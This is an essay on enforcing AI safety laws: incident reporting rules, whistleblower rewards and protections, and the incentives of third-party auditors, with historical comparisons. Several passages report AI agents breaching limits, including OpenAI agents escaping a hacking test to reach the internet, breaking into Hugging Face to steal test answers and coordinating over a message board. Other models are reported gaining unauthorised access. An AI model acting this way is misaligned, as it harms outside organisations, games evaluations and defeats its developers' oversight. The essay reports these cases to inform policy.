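Firms report much less completely when reporting is against their interests. American employers must log work injuries, and a government survey collects the figures. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared that survey with compensation claims and other records in Michigan, using a version of the two-list method for counting fish. They estimated in 2006 that the survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. OSHA's own checks had found little misreporting, but they compared employers' reports with employers' logs, so they would have missed any injury that nobody logged.

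Since 2015, employers have also had to tell OSHA within 24 hours about any amputation or hospital admission. They sent more than 10,000 reports in the first year, but OSHA believed perhaps half of all severe injuries still went unreported. It could not inspect every workplace that reported, so it asked most of those employers to investigate the accident themselves.

When a model misbehaves on its developer's own computers, the developer may hold the only evidence. Industrial accidents are easier for outsiders to discover, because an amputation leaves a hospital record and a boiler explosion, which British law made reportable in 1882, is hard to hide.

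### What AI developers must report

The main AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. An incident can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so a developer that reports one is not always admitting a violation, but the developer still has to decide whether to report it.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
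| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Their developers | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Their developers | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

As adopted in 2024, the EU Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to inform the developer and the authorities immediately. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could qualify. But the deployer would first have to notice the discrimination. That is harder than noticing that a machine has crushed someone's hand, because a tool that scores women slightly too low may never produce an obvious event. The duty does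 not yet apply, so nobody knows how deployers will interpret it.

The American laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. If someone stole a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to injury or death.

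The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

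Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the first two conditions, because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. They doubted that it met the third, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

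A developer often cannot tell whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk until somebody investigates it, and incident reports exist partly to start such investigations. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure, but would let them report most incidents periodically to reduce the burden. In November 2026, California proposed to expand incident reporting and to give itself the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). OpenAI has asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

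### How many reports have developers filed?

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley, and the first annual summary from the Office of Emergency Services is not due until 2027. New York has no count because its reporting duty has not begun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

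If the first summary shows no reports, that could mean that no qualifying incident happened or that developers failed to report one, which is the problem of null compliance again. Something could still have gone wrong without qualifying. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and none of these incidents triggered the law.

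Developers seem more willing to disclose an incident when they expect others to discover it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. But the public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had apparently hijacked a German website in May. These two cases fit the pattern but are too few to establish it.

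Penalties give developers only a weak reason to report, since California's maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the business they could lose over a damaging report. The best argument for keeping reports out of public records is that developers then have less to lose by filing them. But outsiders can't tell when secret reports are missing, whereas researchers were able to notice missing hiring audits in New York City.

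Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary. Officials reading such a summary of the July hack would not learn how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings. Some of these details came out piecemeal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff revealed the message boards at a security conference in August.

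OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their study covered 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, in May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly. An official inspector with the power to demand records would not have had to accept either limit.

### What outside checking added to Anthropic's report

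SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework. But developers write the frameworks themselves, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law does not prescribe particular standards.

Developers can also change their standards. The threshold in Anthropic's policy on novel weapons used to be AI that could "significantly help" attackers. In August 2026 the company changed it to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change may have been justified, but companies have a reason to promise less if the law holds them to their own promises.

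The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

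METR, which tests frontier models, read both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

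The public report had understated the acceleration without stating anything false. A ban on false statements would probably not cover this, and an official who received only the public version would have had no reason to ask about it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A summary can leave out the kind of detail that METR found in the private report.

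METR also made its own estimate, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR relied on interviews and the company's records and did not try the unreleased models.

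Readers cannot check most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

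An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the opposite limits. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, perhaps because the reviewers had seen so much less. If so, fuller access will usually mean that the public can read a smaller share of the evidence.

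A public authority could not publish trade secrets either, but it could demand evidence the company would rather not show, and legislators could hold the authority to account for how it used that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and backed a call for Congress to subpoena the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks but needing government bodies that can verify their claims.

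### Why the people affected rarely complain

METR learned what it did because Anthropic gave it access, which few deployers will ever offer anyone. An authority might therefore hope to hear from the people affected by deployers' software. A mill worker knew how many hours she had worked, but a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection and usually cannot compare it with anyone else's.

Suppose an employer's unlawful tool rejects 10,000 applicants a year. One in ten learns that software scored the applications, one in a hundred of those suspects unfair treatment, and one in ten of those tries to complain. That makes one complaint a year. If a helpline misdirects three-quarters of complaints, as New York City's did, the agency hears about the employer once every four years. A perfect helpline would quadruple that to once a year. Telling every applicant about the software would multiply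 complaints by ten.

Complaints will come mostly from applicants whose employers sent the required notice. An agency that inspected wherever it received complaints might therefore spend most of its time at the more law-abiding firms.

Even an applicant who knows about the software has little evidence of bias. Bias usually shows up as a difference between groups, so an applicant can learn almost nothing about it from their own score. A single resubmitted application exposed iTutorGroup only because its software applied a crude age limit. The same test would probably have missed a tool that lowered older applicants' scores by a few points.

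### Paying informers

People inside a firm can see much more. A recruiter knows how much weight the office gives to the score, which helps determine whether New York City's hiring law applies. Suppose three employees at each violating deployer know about the violation, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The deployer then has about a 3% chance of being reported that year, three times its chance of being caught by a random visit from the hypothetical agency. With 15,000 violators, the agency would receive about 450 tips a year, few enough to follow up with its 1,000 inspections.

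Under the 1833 Act, a complainant could receive half of the fine, a small reward for such reports. Half of a £3 fine was 30 shillings, roughly six weeks' pay for a child old enough to work a full day. That was too little to justify the risk for an adult worker, who might lose a job and be refused work at the other mills in town. The worker who sent the anonymous tip about the mill at Earby evidently valued secrecy more than a share of the fine.

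Modern American schemes pay far more. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In the 2024 financial year, people filed 979 such suits, and the government recovered more than $2.4 billion from these and earlier ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. It awarded $255 million to 47 people that year.

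Rewards seem to bring forward employees who would otherwise stay silent. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and informers can often claim a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

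Rewards also attract many useless tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received nearly 25,000 tips in the same year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A small AI agency would need a way to sort tips before it offered rewards for them.

Under present AI laws, a bounty might be a stronger incentive for employees of deployers than for employees of frontier developers. If California paid 30% of its maximum fine, an informer would get $300,000. An employee of a frontier developer may own shares worth many times that, and could lose them along with the job. New York City's hiring law could in theory produce a fine of $374,000 for a year of unaudited use, and 30% of that is $112,000, more than many recruiters earn in a year. But the city has announced no fines, and without fines a bounty would give employees no reason to inform on their employer. The EU's maximum fines could support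 much larger rewards, though the AI Act does not offer any.

### Protecting employees who speak out

Legal protection is a cheaper alternative to a reward. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovered a hidden incident might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections do not cover contractors.

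EU law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it also applies to people who work for deployers. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an anonymous channel that insiders at model developers can use to report to the office directly.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a protected disclosure from a breach of confidence. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

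The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

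Outsiders have not seen the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, so they cannot judge which account is right. A developer has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but an evaluator needs candid answers from the people who know where the problems are. Employees who cannot tell which conversations might get them fired will probably say less, whatever the company intended.

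California's new protections may not have helped the three researchers even if their account is correct. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not disclosures to private evaluators.

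## Auditors hired by the firms they audit

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it permission. A law can make outside checks compulsory by requiring firms to hire private auditors and send the findings to the government. Visiting all 50,000 deployers would cost the hypothetical agency $170 million a year, but under compulsory audits the deployers would pay that cost themselves.

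Whoever pays an auditor can usually replace it. *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes a typical arrangement in India in which the firm hires the auditor, pays it directly and can dismiss it after a year. An auditor that reports a violation may therefore lose the client and its fees.

An auditor that cares only about money will report a violation if

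c × L ≥ V.

An auditor does better financially by reporting honestly when c × L is greater than V, where V is what the auditor gains by keeping the client happy, c is the chance that someone re-checks the report and finds it false, and L is what the auditor then loses. If an auditor has 100 equally valuable clients and would lose them all if caught, L is 100 times V, so c has to be more than 1%. For an auditor with only three such clients, c has to be more than one in three.

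### Surgeons and the ages of mill children

The factory inspectors of 1833 relied from the start on private doctors to check children's ages. England and Wales did not register births until 1837, so nobody could look up a mill child's age. The *Factories Act 1833* required a child to appear in person before a local surgeon or physician, who, if satisfied, signed a form stating that the child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a child of at least nine. Older children needed a certificate of age before they could work more than nine hours a day.

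An inspector or magistrate then had to countersign the nine-year-old's certificate within three months. If he refused, he had to give his reasons in writing, and the parents could appeal to the local magistrates' court free of charge. But the countersigner did not have to see the child, and in a cotton town he might own a mill. The Act also let families use any doctor in the neighbourhood, so if one refused, they could try another.

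Parents and owners both gained from a false certificate. A child who passed for 13 could work a full day for a full day's pay. The owner got a cheap worker and legal protection, because the Act treated the certificate as sufficient evidence of age. Forgers risked up to two months in prison. A parent whose child worked illegally could be fined 20 shillings, little more than four weeks' pay for a full-time child in the late 1830s. The surgeon probably had other patients among the same families and mill owners, and no reason to offend them.

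Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reproduces two complaints about the result. In May 1836 the MP J. S. Poulter told the House of Commons that false certificates were common, that people dressed children to look older, and that he could name 11-year-olds certified as 13. James Harrison, a doctor in Preston, wrote to Leonard Horner that "the truth is rarely told", because employers and parents had good reasons to lie.

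Harrison began measuring the children instead of relying on what people told him. He refused to certify a child as 11 below a height of 4 feet 1 inch, as 12 below 4 feet 2 inches, or as 13 below 4 feet 3 inches. According to Martin, Horner also experimented with height and the state of a child's teeth because he trusted neither the surgeons' impressions nor baptismal certificates.

Height was a crude test of age. An eleven-year-old only two inches above Harrison's minimum for that age could pass for thirteen, while a stunted thirteen-year-old could lose the right to a full day's wages. But a second person could expose a false height by measuring the child again, whereas nobody could prove that a surgeon had lied about his impression of a child's strength.

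Even after reliable birth certificates existed, Horner told surgeons to keep using his tests of strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases. Martin thinks Horner probably exceeded his powers in doing so. By then, the Factory Act of 1844 had let inspectors appoint certifying surgeons, which made it harder for families and owners to shop around for a lenient one.

### The Gujarat experiment

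Nobody counted how many of the surgeons' certificates were false. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) counted false reports by pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a way to make the auditors more honest.

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditors visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

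The scheme had safeguards that would look strict in an AI law. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor and close a plant that filed no audit.

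These safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $210. The average price was about $510, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $850, so many auditors probably did not take all the required samples. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly used them.

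The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About nine in ten were textile plants. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $960, in the first year.
- Experts, mostly from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically within a week.
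- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors received about $745 per plant, the middle third $850 and the most accurate third about $1,120.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers compared both groups' reports with independent measurements. The table shows how many readings of particulates (soot and dust) from the plants' boilers fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

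| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Difference | 54 points | 25 points |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 80% across all pollutants, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one. The International Growth Centre goes further in its summary, calling the new reports statistically equal to the truth. That seems too generous for particulates, since many readings still fell suspiciously close to the limit.

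The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, boiler emissions averaged more than 250 parts per million of particulates at plants in the old system and less than 200 at plants in the reformed system, against a limit of 150. A standard measure of organic waste in water fell by half. Across all pollutants, the average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, according to J-PAL, the research centre that ran the study. The extra random inspections that the same researchers tested in Gujarat reduced pollution by about half as much, too little to distinguish from chance.

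The researchers estimated that the reforms cost about $580 per plant each year, $400 for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. They valued the fall in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the rates at which China and Colombia tax the same pollutants. They called both figures tentative and could not rule out that the reforms brought no net benefit.

Better audits also did nothing about plants that filed no audit report. In 2010, 30% of plants in the reformed system and 36% of the others filed no report, and the regulator often took no action. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how Gujarat nevertheless adopted part of the reform in 2015, when new guidelines required auditors to be assigned at random.

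### Which change made auditors honest?

Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more accurately at the plants where the reforms applied. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system had random assignment, central payment and back-checks at once. The fee was also nearly twice the average market price, so some auditors may have become more accurate because they could afford to do the work. A state that adopted only random assignment and left the price at $510 might see a much smaller improvement in accuracy.

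Back-checks and accuracy pay each seem to have improved accuracy. The researchers could look at their effects separately because some auditors had experienced more back-checks than others, and accuracy pay began only in the second year. But this evidence is weaker than the main result, because auditors might have become more accurate in the second year for other reasons, such as practice.

The changes are worth using together because an auditor gains less by pleasing a plant that cannot choose its auditor. This makes V smaller, so a lower chance of a back-check is enough to keep the auditor honest.

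Duflo and colleagues also considered the policy that Becker's model recommends, very few back-checks with very heavy penalties. They rejected it partly because it would invite bribery. If a regulator judges an auditor on a single back-check, the auditor has to bribe only one person and has a lot to gain by doing so.

### The PIP breast implants

An auditor can also fail by checking the wrong things, even without taking its client's side. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. More than 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation licensed to certify products before sale. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

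TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always by appointment. It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a case brought by a German patient. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before each visit, much as the owner at Earby hid children in the latrines. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

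The court held that the rules at the time did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but did require it to act if it saw evidence of a problem. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its design documents and quality system, which were in order. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

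Random assignment might not have prevented this, because a notified body picked by lottery could also have scheduled its visits in advance and read the same documents. The EU has since begun requiring notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years.

### Audits under the new AI laws

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the enacted SB 315) will require each large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

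This rule prevents the crudest way of buying a clean report, which is a contract that pays the auditor a bonus for one. Plants in Gujarat did not need such a contract, because auditors knew that a plant could hire someone else the next year. An Illinois developer can also replace its auditor, and the audit provisions do not limit how many years it may keep one it likes.

The auditor is entitled to see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to read material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must explain the methods, name the people involved and describe every material breach. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still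 redact trade secrets and security details. An official who suspects that an audit was careless might therefore be unable to see the evidence.

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, notified bodies certify only some high-risk systems. These are AI in products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Developers of software for hiring, education and credit certify it themselves. Their customers, the deployers, generally need no audit, whereas New York City requires the employer to get one.

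| | Gujarat's reformed system | Illinois, from 2028 | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A lottery | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor can see | The plant and its emissions | All necessary material, with limits on copying | Documents and data, and the model itself if these are not enough |
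| Who re-checks | Outside experts, after 20% of visits | Nobody routinely | National authorities supervise the notified bodies |

EU law makes it somewhat harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Notified bodies have to tell each other when they refuse or withdraw a certificate, and a developer applying under the AI Act's own procedure must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere.

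Illinois could move closer to Gujarat's system without a new tax. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state may charge large frontier developers a fee, divided among them, to cover the cost of running the Act. The legislature could have the state collect audit fees the same way and let officials assign the auditors. A developer that skips its audit faces the Act's usual penalties, but only if the Attorney General sues.

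Payment in kind is a further problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the July 2026 hack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A central pool could pay for computing, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models.

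### How many auditors are there, and who checks them?

Compulsory audits would move the shortage of inspectors to the private sector. If one auditor can examine 50 deployers a year, as the hypothetical inspectors do, 50,000 deployers would need 1,000 auditors. Under Gujarat's limit of 15 clients per team, the deployers would need more than 3,300 teams. New York City's law produced only 11 identifiable audit firms in more than a year. If a country required audits of every deployer at once, most of the new auditors would have little experience and would compete on price.

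Auditing frontier developers requires much less labour but rarer skills. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so ten such assessments a year would occupy fewer than three full-time teams. But few organisations could do the work, and many of the people with the right knowledge have worked for a frontier developer or may want to.

These organisations would also have few clients, which affects their honesty. An auditor with three equally valuable clients reports honestly only if a false report has at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. If a back-check exposes a false report half the time, an authority would need to re-check two-thirds of the audits. With ten developers, that means about seven back-checks a year, which the AI Office could manage. The Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, and Stan reports that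 Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

An agency with a small staff makes much better use of it by re-checking audits than by inspecting deployers directly. When the hypothetical agency inspects deployers, a violator has a 1% chance of being caught, so only a fine of 100 times the gain will deter it. If the agency spends the same 1,000 visits re-checking audits, the chance of catching a false report is also 1%. But an auditor with 100 clients would lose all of them if it lost its licence, which is 100 times what it gains from one client, provided the agency really would take the licence away.

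The threat of closure weakens as audit firms grow. An agency could not easily close a firm with 10,000 clients, because all of them would need a new auditor at the same time. Capping each firm's share of the market would help, as would suspending individual auditors instead of the whole firm.

A regulator could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, in which a shop owner secretly adds $20 to the till to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought it impractical for pollution because the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. Faults are easy to plant in software, though. A regulator could alter a hiring tool to mark down older applicants, then give it to an auditor and see whether the audit found the fault. The test would harm no applicants, and the regulator would know the right answer in advance.

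### Standards and licences for auditors

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has agreed on equivalent ones for frontier model safety. Two auditors could therefore examine the same developer to different depths and both comply with the Act.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, the auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest is meant to be reliable enough for rival governments to base an agreement on it. If each audit were labelled with its level, readers would at least know how much the auditor could see.

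California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. It also reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

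The other law, SB 813, requires the state to certify "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. These bodies will assess AI systems and models, and must be independent of the companies they assess. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply. An earlier version offered companies a reason to take part. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), certified companies would have received some protection from legal liability in return for meeting a higher standard of care.

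Limiting a company's liability in exchange for a certificate would make false certificates more valuable. A mill owner had good reason to want a surgeon's certificate because it protected him in court, and a software company would have the same reason to want a certificate that limited its liability. This protection is much safer to offer if a company loses it when a back-check shows that the certificate was wrong.

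Other legislatures are moving more cautiously. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for verification organisations, reports that Virginia ordered a study of them in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature later passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. In Congress, a draft bill of June 2026 would require large model developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed organisations, according to a blog post by the software company Airia.

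### Competing private regulators

These schemes resemble a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A government would instead set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

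The private regulators would compete for clients, so they would have a reason to find cheap and effective methods. They could pay specialists more than a ministry can, and one regulator could serve companies in several countries. The government would check whether each regulator's clients achieved the required results, and would withdraw the regulator's licence if they did not.

Competition is also the main danger, because companies may prefer the regulator that asks least of them. Gujarat's auditors competed too, and they produced cheap reports that nobody believed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's checks to prevent this. A lenient regulator would attract clients at first but lose its licence when its clients' results turned out badly.

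This works only if the government can observe the results. It can count car accidents, and it could compare hiring decisions across thousands of employers to see which regulator's clients treated applicants unfairly. Catastrophes caused by frontier models are too rare to compare. A careless regulator and a careful one might both have perfect records for years before one of them had a disaster. Regulatory markets therefore suit deployers better than frontier developers, even though the recent bills for compulsory audits mostly concern developers.

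### Auditors inside the laboratories

A frontier developer may train, use and replace a model unobserved between annual audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories. A Californian bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

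The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They can walk into the control room unannounced and hear about problems that never appear in a written report. An auditor stationed in an AI laboratory could similarly attend the meeting where the developer decides whether a model is ready, and ask to see a test it had decided not to publish.

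Constant contact with staff can also make auditors less independent. Like the factory inspectors who stayed with mill owners, an auditor who eats lunch with the same engineers every day may come to see the company's problems as they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its inspectors to another site after at most seven years. It also employs them itself, although the industry's fees cover most of its costs. An AI auditor on the developer's payroll would have the same close contact without that protection.

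### Do auditors check paperwork or behaviour?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want. Auditors passed PIP's quality documents for years while its factory used the wrong silicone.

The Illinois audit is open to this objection. The auditor must decide whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and how good its internal controls are. But the developer writes the framework, as in California, so a developer that commits to little can pass easily. The Act does not require the auditor to run its own model evaluations. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the duty with audits of large online platforms under the EU's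 Digital Services Act. Those audits also check companies against legal duties that leave them much freedom over how to comply.

The Gujarat results show that audits can change behaviour. But those auditors measured chimney emissions, and the regulator sometimes closed plants that polluted too much. Without the threat of closure, the plants would have had little reason to pollute less, even with more accurate reports.

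An AI auditor can check more directly what a developer does, even when the law covers only a framework. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use it. The auditor could read the policy and interview the manager responsible for it. A better auditor would take the computing logs, pick 20 internal releases at random and look for test results dated before each one. If the developer had skipped the test for a tenth of its releases, a sample of 20 would include at least one untested release 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The auditor could then repeat a few of the tests to check the scores.

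An auditor can test a live hiring tool with invented applications instead of analysing a spreadsheet the employer prepared. These tests take longer than reading documents and are more likely to reveal problems, so a firm that chooses its own auditor has little reason to pay for them.

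## Enlisting suppliers, insurers and leading firms

A regulator with few inspectors could use the help of insurers, software vendors and an industry's leading companies, as long as their interests are close enough to the public's. An auditor chosen by the firm it audits has little reason to look hard for faults, but an insurer has more because it pays if something goes wrong. Vendors and leading companies may also want other firms to behave well, and they usually understand the technology better than officials do. Victorian Britain relied on this kind of help for decades to prevent steam boiler explosions.

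### Private inspection of steam boilers

Boilers became more dangerous in the early nineteenth century, when engineers began to run them at three or more times the old pressure. Many owners did not understand the new equipment, and some workers put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure further. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and the deaths they caused rose from 209 to 710. Better record-keeping explains some of the rise, but deaths grew faster than the steam power in use.

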